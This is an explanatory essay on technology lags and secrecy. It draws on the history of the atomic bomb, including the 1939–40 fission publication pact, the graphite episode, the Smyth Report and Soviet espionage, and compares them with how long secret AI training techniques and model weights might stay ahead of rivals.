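# Nuclear and Military Secrecy as a Precedent for the Spread of Secret AI Techniques

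## What a technology lag is and what secrecy can protect

A technology lag is the time between one developer achieving something and a rival matching it. Governments that build a new weapon usually keep its design secret, hoping to lengthen the lag. In the twentieth century they did so with the atomic bomb, the jet engine and the stealth aircraft, which is hard to detect by radar. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now keep many of their training techniques secret too, so the older cases are evidence of how much time secrecy might gain them.

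Lags have been much shorter in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates the next three countries' first tests to 1952 (Britain), 1960 (France) and 1964 (China). In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, had trailed the frontier, meaning the most capable systems of the day, by an average of four months since January.

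Better secrecy does not explain the difference. By October 1945 a Soviet spy had handed over a very detailed description of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still took almost four more years to test its own. It spent most of that lag on something other than finding out how the Americans had built theirs.

### Idea lag and build lag

A technology lag can be split into an idea lag, the time until a rival knows how something was done, and a build lag, the time until the rival has a working version of its own.

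The early history of plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel an atomic bomb, shows that a country's lag in having an idea may be a poor guide to its lag in building the technology. American physicists concluded from theory in May 1940 that plutonium should work in a bomb. By Ord's account, German physicists reached the same conclusion in July 1940 and British physicists in early 1941, while Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, through espionage. The idea lag was two months for Germany, under a year for Britain and almost three years for the Soviet Union. Yet Germany never built a bomb, and the Soviet Union, the last of the three to have the idea, tested one three years before Britain did.

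Spies and careless authors mostly pass on explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, such as drawings, formulas and computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't get from documents. Because it is harder to pass on, the build lag can last long after the idea lag has closed.

### Which two events a figure measures

The length of a lag depends on which events mark its start and end, and a different choice of either can change the figure several times over. The Soviet lag was four years from the first American test to the first Soviet one. The Soviet effort took ten years if it is counted from 1939, when the official nuclear programme began. But the German invasion of 1941 pushed that programme far down the list of priorities, and when it revived in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The effort took six years from that revival,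 and four from the expansion that followed the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

The United States took six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission to build a working bomb. Ord divides this into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. If the Soviet expansion of 1945 is equivalent to the American commitment of 1942, the Americans needed three years of major commitment and the Soviets four. On that reading, the Soviet Union was only slightly slower at building a bomb, and most of the lag came from its later start.

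The event that ends a lag can also be ambiguous. The United States exploded its first fusion bomb, a type more powerful than the fission bomb, in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1953 that used fusion but drew most of its energy from fission, and it tested its first true fusion bomb in 1955. The lag is therefore one year or three, depending on which test counts. Britain acquired long-range ballistic missiles in 1968 by buying them from the United States, so that date is a poor guide to how fast Britain could have built its own. An aircraft's first flight and its entry into service can be years apart.

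AI figures have the same weakness, and it matters more because the lags are so short. Epoch AI lists o3, a model from the American company OpenAI, as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Those dates are almost four months apart, which is about the average lag of the open-weight models. The measured lag also depends on which rivals and period are compared. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months when it compared Chinese models with American ones since 2023.

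### The critical path

Suppose a rival starts from nothing on the day the leader succeeds. It has four things to do: decide to try, learn how, obtain the materials and plant, and make the thing work. If each step has to wait for the one before, the lag is their sum:

lag = decide + learn + materials and plant + make it work

Large projects rarely run that way. A government can order ore and pour concrete while its scientists are still studying the design. If learning and plant construction start together once the decision has fallen, only the slower of the two counts:

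lag = decide + the longer of (learn, materials and plant) + make it work

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that determines when the project finishes. Speeding up any other step doesn't make the project finish sooner, and slowing one down doesn't delay the project until the delay is long enough to put that step on the critical path.

An invented example shows how this affects the value of a secret. A country needs 6 months to decide, 36 months to obtain materials and build the plant, and 12 months to make the device work. The time it needs to learn the design depends on how well the leading country guards it.

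| The leader's secrecy | Months to learn the design | Lag if the steps follow one another | Lag if learning and plant construction overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spies take the design at once | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Moderate | 18 | 72 | 54 |
| Tight | 36 | 90 | 54 |
| Very tight | 48 | 102 | 66 |

When the steps follow one another, every month that secrecy adds to learning adds a month to the lag. When they overlap, the first 36 months of secrecy do not add to the lag, and a spy who steals the entire design saves the rival no time, because the plant would not have been ready any sooner.

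A rival that can rent its plant might need 1 month to decide, 2 to get the equipment, 6 to learn the technique and 3 to make it work. It can get the equipment while it learns, so its lag is 10 months. Doubling the learning time raises the lag to 16 months. This rival is much closer behind than the first, but each month that secrecy adds to learning delays it more, because it has the equipment before it has learned the technique. The length of a lag therefore doesn't by itself show how well secrecy works.

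Two things complicate the model. First, rivals often start before the leader has finished, and any work they have already done shortens the lag. All five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb before anyone had one. Second, secrecy can delay a rival's decision to start as well as slow its learning. Before 1945 no government could be sure that a bomb was feasible at a price it could afford, or that the work would take years and not decades. Using the weapon reveals that it is feasible. Ord counts this single bit of information among the most important secrets of all, because a government that has it knows its money will not be wasted.

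### Two routes to an atomic bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom. The split releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei, and the chain reaction grows until the material blows itself apart. Only certain materials, called fissile materials, can be used. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only 0.7 per cent of the lighter form, uranium-235, that a bomb needs. One way to make a bomb is to separate out the uranium-235. The two forms are chemically identical, so separation takes enormous plants, but the bomb itself is comparatively easy to design. The other way is to run natural uranium in a nuclear reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it far more cheaply. But a plutonium bomb is harder to design, because it works only if explosives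 crush the metal inward with great precision, a technique called implosion.

A rival needs only uranium-235 or plutonium, not both. Ord draws the whole project as a chart in which some boxes require every item inside them and others require only one. Fission, the chain reaction, political commitment and a bomb design were all necessary, while the two materials were alternatives. The time a rival takes to complete a box depends on the slowest item if all are necessary, and on the fastest if any one is enough. Hiding one of the alternative routes therefore extends the leader's lead by at most the extra time the next fastest route takes.

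Separating uranium-235 took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the all-out American programme of 1942 to 1945. The plutonium plant took another 20 per cent, and scientific work, both theoretical and practical, took 8 per cent. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people. Judging by these figures, materials and plant took most of the effort, though money is an imperfect measure of time. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few talented people make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and labour produce, and he warns that costs understate the importance of insight. Scientists were cheap to hire, but no government could get many more of them during the war.

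Some knowledge has to come before the building work, because it determines what to build. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator (a material that slows the neutrons) formed a uniform mixture. They calculated in 1940 that such a reactor would need uranium enriched in uranium-235, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In 1943 espionage revealed that the Americans and the British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then reconsidered the layout and almost immediately found that spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator would work. This small piece of information was on the project's critical path, while the thousands of pages of detail that came later may not have been.

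### How a language model is made

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a set of learned numbers that can have hundreds of billions of entries. In pretraining, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

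Both stages need computing power, or compute, on a scale that only large data centres full of specialised chips can supply. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. Chips and data centres correspond roughly to the reactors and separation plants of a bomb programme. A large difference is that companies can rent chips and data centres.

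Developers need methods as well as compute and data. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods such as reinforcement learning from human ratings, and techniques that make a finished model more capable or cheaper to run. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

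With enough chips, a thief who steals a frontier model's weights can run it at once without doing any research of his own. On the critical path, he skips the learning, the training plant and most of the work of making the model function, whereas stealing an algorithmic insight shortens only the learning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. For a rival that has all three, the recipe may be more useful than any single model because it can improve every model the rival trains afterwards.

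Insights are also harder to guard than weights, which can sit on a few secured servers. An insight may exist in code, internal documents, slides and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. Some of the most valuable insights can be stated briefly. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design used in modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also sometimes infer a technique from a released product, though a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. They could infer the general concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

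The RAND report uses "shelf life" to mean how long an insight stays valuable. A rival may discover the same technique independently, which ends the idea lag without any theft, or the field may move on and make the technique obsolete while it is still secret. The advantage lasts only weeks for some insights and possibly years for others. The atomic bomb of 1945 had no comparable problem with obsolescence, since a rival that matched it four years later still acquired a formidable weapon.

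### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Secrecy comes up mainly in the works on early development, whose authors disagree about it. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to stop his colleagues from publishing on fission and found that they had limited or ambiguous success. Ord doubts that developers of powerful AI could keep their key ideas from rivals for long. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation requires.

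The main objection to the comparison is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Critics add that private companies lead AI development, that software is hard to detect and monitor, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that the analogy does not have to be close to be useful. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals.

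That reply is persuasive for concepts and warnings, but it does not justify applying numbers from the nuclear case to AI. The Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb, which is no reason to expect an AI secret to last four years. The method of asking which step held a rival up does apply to AI, since any project to match a technology has a critical path.

The general-purpose objection still matters for measuring a lag. Instruments can detect a nuclear test from far away, but no single event shows that one AI developer has matched another, because a model may have caught up in mathematics and still trail in computer security. The jet engine is a closer parallel on this point. Manufacturers sell jet engines to airlines as well as air forces and keep improving them, so a rival that copies one engine may find the leader already building the next.

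## What the United States kept secret about the atomic bomb, and how long it expected the secret to last

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to England to escape the Nazis, was the first person to try to keep atomic research secret. In 1933 he thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. British physicists were unenthusiastic about the plan. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the elements he was then considering.

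### Asking physicists not to publish

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938 and published almost at once. According to Ord, within about a week of the news spreading, three physicists had independently realized that fission might cause a chain reaction: Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California. It was too late to hide that idea. But a chain reaction can keep going only if each fission releases enough neutrons, and nobody had yet measured how many it released. Leo Szilard wanted to keep that number secret.

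In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart pieced together what happened next from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard had moved to New York, where he argued for secrecy to Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie, promising to cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and in March it published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

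The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then talked a reluctant Fermi into asking the journal to delay printing. A cable to Paris on 31 March proposed that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that journals not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promptly promised support, and a group in Washington working on the same problem agreed to withhold its future papers.

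Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of American physics. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

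Secrecy in 1939 would therefore have delayed the decision to start, though it is hard to say for how long. Weart thinks that only Paris and Columbia were running this kind of experiment, so a pact between them would have covered the groups closest to the answer. But the discovery of fission had already been published, and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves once they thought it worth doing. It seems plausible that secrecy would have delayed them by months, but not by years.

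When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but scientists in the neutral United States continued. Szilard pressed a government committee on uranium to act, and in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists might censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper calculating that a reactor would probably work. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, because they had not seen its connection to fission.

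The protests that followed helped settle the matter. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that the authors kept the credit. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war. The war probably explains why this attempt worked when the 1939 scheme, which had protected credit in much the same way, did not. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

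Even complete censorship could not stop rivals from having the same ideas. German physicists thought of a plutonium bomb about two months after Turner agreed to withhold his paper.

### The graphite episode

Graphite is the case most often cited for the value of this censorship. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed hardly any neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

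In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart argues that if the Americans had published Fermi's figure, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". On this view, American secrecy kept Germany from discovering its mistake. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, also treats the measurement as mistaken, though he considers the experiment well conceived and well executed.

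Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reach a different conclusion after recalculating the wartime results. Physicists express absorption as a capture cross section, the effective target area that an atom presents to a neutron. They measure it in millibarns, and for a moderator a lower number is better. Bothe measured how far neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite and calculated the cross section from the formula

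σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

Here σₐ is the capture cross section, N the number of atoms in a given volume, L the distance the neutrons spread and σₛ the scattering cross section, which measures how readily neutrons bounce off the atoms. Both the Germans and the Americans used a scattering figure from 1935 that was too low, which made their capture figures about a fifth too high.

| Graphite | Wartime capture figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure |
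| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens, the purest Germany made in quantity | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade (US) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite (US) | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer Carbon, 1942 (US) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, nuclear grade, 1942 (US) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

Bothe did make an error. Another German physicist had calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if the capture figure was below 7.8 millibarns. Bothe burned some of his graphite to find how much of the absorption came from impurities in the ash. He subtracted that amount and was left with 7.5, plus or minus 1, for carbon itself. But the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and much of the boron had escaped during the burning. Fermi ran into the same puzzle within two weeks of Bothe. Szilard guessed that boron was evaporating, and a physicist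 at the National Carbon company told him that any such loss would be small.

Even with the error corrected, Siemens graphite was a poor moderator, and a reactor built from it would have had to be impractically large. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the boron but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Park and colleagues think this was reasonable for Germany at the time. Heating graphite does not remove boron, and the chlorine treatment that does dates from 1947. The alternative was to start from a raw material with little boron. The best was petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, but Germany's supply of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce because the steel industry needed it.

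The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. National Carbon told Szilard that producing boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to do. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited the Speer Carbon Company and learned that coke from a nearby Pennsylvania refinery was exceptionally pure. The government then gave the graphite the highest wartime priority and took over National Carbon's production. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Fermi's team used the last delivery to complete the world's first working reactor.

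If the *Physical Review* had printed Fermi's figure in 1940, the Germans would have had good reason to blame Bothe's result on impurities, because it would have matched the roughly 3 millibarns that Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had already predicted for pure carbon. They might then have looked for cleaner graphite a year or so earlier. They would still have had to find the coke and win a share of it from the steelmakers, and publishing Fermi's figure would not have helped with either. They might also have missed the paper. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite as a moderator in the same journal in 1940, and the countries that needed the information apparently took no notice. American secrecy may have delayed the German project, but the graphite episode is weak evidence that it prevented a German reactor.

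### Leaks that needed no spy

A published paper helps only readers who know why it matters. The Soviets first used the Berkeley paper on neptunium three years after it appeared, when their spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. Censorship can also reveal information. According to Ord, Soviet scientists concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. He doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this, since continuing to publish harmless papers under the same names would have taken up the time of the people the project most needed.

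The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible and that a country with American knowledge and resources could build one. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), an essay on the history of nuclear secrecy, calls the bombing the moment when "the biggest secret was out".

Ord explains why this fact matters by comparing a weapons programme to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays his bid but only the winner gets the prize. A government that spends too little on a bomb loses the money and gets no weapon, and before 1945 no government knew how much it would need to spend.

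A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty mattered. A programme is worth starting if the value of the bomb to the government, multiplied by the chance of getting one in time, is greater than the programme's cost. The American programme cost a little under $2 billion. A government that gave such a programme one chance in ten (an invented figure) would have to value the bomb at almost $20 billion to justify starting. Once a bomb has exploded, any country with the necessary industry is almost certain to succeed in time, so a value of $2 billion is enough. The plant still costs as much and takes as long to build, but far more governments have reason to build it.

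The behaviour of wartime governments fits this account. At the end of 1941, with the war going badly, the German army decided that it could justify uranium research only if an application in the foreseeable future was certain. Nobody could promise that, so the army handed the work to a civilian ministry. British research helped persuade the United States to make a major commitment by showing how a bomb could work. The country then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. The Soviet Union began expanding its bomb program immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945.

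For most of the war, the Americans themselves did not know whether an atomic bomb was feasible. They became certain on 16 July 1945, when they tested the first bomb in New Mexico, and they revealed that it worked three weeks later by using the weapon. The government could have kept its feasibility secret for longer only by leaving the bomb unused and untested.

### Compartmentalization at Los Alamos

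Until then the army had kept the Manhattan Project secret through fences, censorship, background checks and compartmentalization, the rule that people should know only what their job requires. Shapin cites a historian's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Seven members of Congress had been officially informed. Vice-President Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president in April 1945.

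The rule worked less well for scientists. Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bombs were designed, told General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, that technical progress required scientists to talk freely across their specialities. Groves gave way for the sake of speed, and Oppenheimer held regular colloquia at which the heads of the research divisions shared their problems and results. As a result, the people with the most valuable knowledge had access to more of it than the rule allowed. One of the physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

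Compartmentalization is most useful when workers can do their jobs without understanding the purpose, as most of those who built and ran the separation plants could. It hinders people who are trying to solve a problem that nobody yet understands. The Manhattan Project had far more workers of the first kind, so it could keep half a million past and present employees mostly ignorant while its senior scientists shared information with one another.

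### The Smyth Report

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Smyth. It described the physics of chain reactions, the main methods of making fissile material and the organisation of the work, but left out implosion, which the Nagasaki bomb used. The book had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and a Russian translation soon followed.

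Groves, who was strict about security, commissioned the Smyth Report. He knew that thousands of scientists would go home after the war and talk, and that journalists would question them. A published account would show everyone what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Von Hippel explains in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that officials thought it impossible to keep the basic science or the broad facts about the large plants secret. Groves warned in his preface that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

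Smyth disclosed some information that physicists had earlier worked hard to keep secret. He wrote that by June 1940 the Columbia group thought the easiest chain reaction would come from a "heterogeneous mixture of graphite and uranium", and that Fermi, Szilard and Anderson had improved the measurement of carbon's capture cross section that spring. Soviet physicists had missed the idea of arranging the uranium in separate lumps until 1943, but Smyth's book made it public in August 1945.

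Scientists could also easily cross the line between public and secret information by reasoning. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on the bomb. According to Physics Today (2012), they started from the Smyth Report and extrapolated where their own knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a volume for publication.

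One deletion from the book seems to have backfired. The first printing contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from running. Some products of fission absorb neutrons, and as they build up they can shut down the chain reaction. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September left the sentence out. Ord reports that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and that the omission alerted them to the importance of poisoning. The Russian translation closely followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence, which confirms that the translators had both versions. It is unknown how much time the discovery saved. Soviet engineers would have met the problem anyway when they ran a large reactor at high power, but the warning allowed them to plan for it.

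American officials disagreed about whether the report was a mistake. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin traces the disagreement to two ideas of what a rival needs. Groves wanted to protect the most technical details because he thought a country without them would be stuck for years, even if it knew the general plan. His opponents thought the general plan would save a rival the most time. The United States had pursued several methods of making fissile material in parallel because it could not tell which would work. In their view, a country that knew which methods worked could skip the failures and work out the details itself.

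Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because it mainly confirmed information their spies had already supplied. The two judgements are compatible, because spies' reports were too sensitive to show to many people, whereas Soviet managers could hand a published book to the thousands of engineers they were recruiting. The report would have been far more useful to a country without spies in the Manhattan Project.

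Congress took a stricter approach to secrecy than Groves had. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how a bill first backed by scientists who wanted less secrecy acquired a sweeping secrecy clause in April 1946, two months after Groves leaked to the press news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The resulting Atomic Energy Act created the category "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons or fissile material, regardless of who had produced it. The maximum penalty for passing such data to a foreign power was death.

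Several people had argued that the scientific ideas behind the bomb were the wrong thing to guard. Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that what mattered was the practical methods of production, which formulas alone would not convey. According to CERN Courier, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had tried to tell policy makers that the ideas could not be kept secret and that many countries could make bombs if they had fissile material. A State Department report in March 1946 proposed international control of uranium in place of secrecy, but negotiations with the Soviet Union failed, and the United States was left to rely on secrecy and its hold over the world's uranium.

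### How long the monopoly would last

What the United States would gain from this depended on how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the forecasts that Americans made between 1945 and 1948. The last column of the table adds each estimate to the date it was made.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Bomb expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
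| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years for a great power starting without ideas of its own | 1950–65 |
| Szilard, to Congress | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, probably 20 | 1960–65 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Senator Vandenberg | April 1946 | No more than 5 years | By 1951 |
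| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | No date |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | At least 4 years, possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | About 4 years | 1952 |

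The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Vandenberg's first guess was too early, and almost every other forecast was too late. Some Americans had expected the Soviets would never succeed. Less than a year before the test, the CIA estimated a probable date that was almost four years too late.

People with more access to secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Gordin connects this with what they thought was difficult about building a bomb. Many physicists saw it mainly as a physics problem, and they knew from before the war that Soviet physicists were good. Groves was a construction engineer who had built the Pentagon and then an entire nuclear industry, and he didn't believe that a country ruined by war could do the same. He also knew that an American-led trust had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, a highly classified arrangement that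 few others knew about.

Groves was right about the obstacles. Gordin finds that a shortage of uranium, ruined industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project most. Most of the physicists underestimated these obstacles, because they did not know about the uranium shortage and gave less weight to industry. They still predicted the date more accurately than Groves, because they also failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would overcome the obstacles, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence that knowledge was the main barrier.

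Stalin could direct the economy towards the bomb however much a hungry population suffered, and he could take chemical plants from the countries his army had occupied. He sent prospectors across Central Asia, and uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it. According to the head of the Soviet project, ore captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Groves had assumed an ordinary government that had only the uranium deposits known in 1945.

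Some forecasts were also too long because they allowed several years from 1945 for the Soviets to learn the science, when Soviet scientists had been working on the physics since the middle of the war and were already well advanced. In September 1945 Groves allowed three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems. His wording leaves open whether the five years came after the three. The bomb was due in 1953 if they did, or in 1950, only a year after the actual test, if the Soviets could build plants while their scientists were still learning.

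Forecasters often did not say exactly what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile, and those events could be years apart. Many people settled on five years for different reasons, and their agreement made the figure look more reliable than it was. Some also kept giving the same figure as time passed, counting five years first from 1945, then from 1947 and then from 1949.

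American intelligence had no agents inside the Soviet Union, so it could do little to correct these errors. Several well-placed Soviet agents had worked inside the Manhattan Project, but none of the forecasts explicitly allowed for the information they had passed on. Groves, who knew more about the spying than the other forecasters, seems not to have considered it at all.

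## What Soviet spies obtained and how much time it saved

Soviet spies sent Moscow information about the atomic bomb from September 1941 until after the war. The first important item was a summary of British research, and the most detailed was a description of the Nagasaki bomb. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages in total. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But the information could save time only if the Soviet project could act on it, and for most of the war the project had almost no uranium.

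### British research and plutonium, 1941–43

In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a secret group of scientists advising the British government, reported that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible. According to Ord, John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary in September. Cairncross was private secretary to a minister with access to top-secret war files, and Soviet intelligence had probably recruited him at Cambridge. Moscow learned of the British results about as early as most American scientists did, because the head of the American uranium committee had filed away his copy without showing it to them.

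*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), which draws on Russian publications, attributes the September message to another spy, the British diplomat Donald Maclean. The message described a 16 September meeting, chaired by Lord Hankey, which concluded that a bomb could be ready in two years. Cairncross seems the likelier source because he worked for Hankey.

Stalin did not believe the first reports. According to Shamberg, he thought such a powerful bomb was impossible and suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste scarce resources. The German army was advancing, and Soviet nuclear physicists had switched to war work. Igor Kurchatov, the Leningrad physicist who later led the bomb project, was demagnetising warships to protect them from mines. But reports kept arriving from Britain, and in March 1942 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, summarised them in a letter to Stalin.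 The physicist Georgi Flerov also wrote to Stalin that year, after noticing that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission.

On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and to report on whether a bomb was possible. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says that the leadership acted on the advice of scientists, which intelligence reports supported. Spying therefore probably contributed to this decision, although the order came a year after the first intelligence report.

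In March 1943 Kurchatov learned two facts of more practical use from intelligence documents. A reactor could run on natural uranium, which Soviet calculations in 1940 had seemed to rule out, and it would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Ord names Klaus Fuchs as the source of both facts, but with a question mark. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and joined its bomb research in May 1941. Ord also writes that the Soviets learned about plutonium through espionage in the United States, and Fuchs did not move there until December 1943. He could have heard about plutonium from British colleagues, so he may have been the source, but this is unproven. The date is more certain than the source, because Kurchatov's comments on the documents survive from that month.

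Ord suggests that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The MAUD summary fits the short end of that range, but plutonium falls outside it, with a lag of almost three years.

### The design of the bomb, 1944–45

Information about implosion came from inside Los Alamos. One source was Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the Soviet spies and their motives, describes how Hall, at 19, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to help. He argued that the Soviet Union had to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

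Ord gives two dates for the implosion leak. In his list of spies, Hall described the implosion bomb in October 1944, but in his list of leaks, Moscow first learned in March 1945, from an unknown source, that implosion might be useful. In March 1945 Kurchatov wrote an assessment of material on implosion, so the later date may be when he read the material, months after a spy handed it over.

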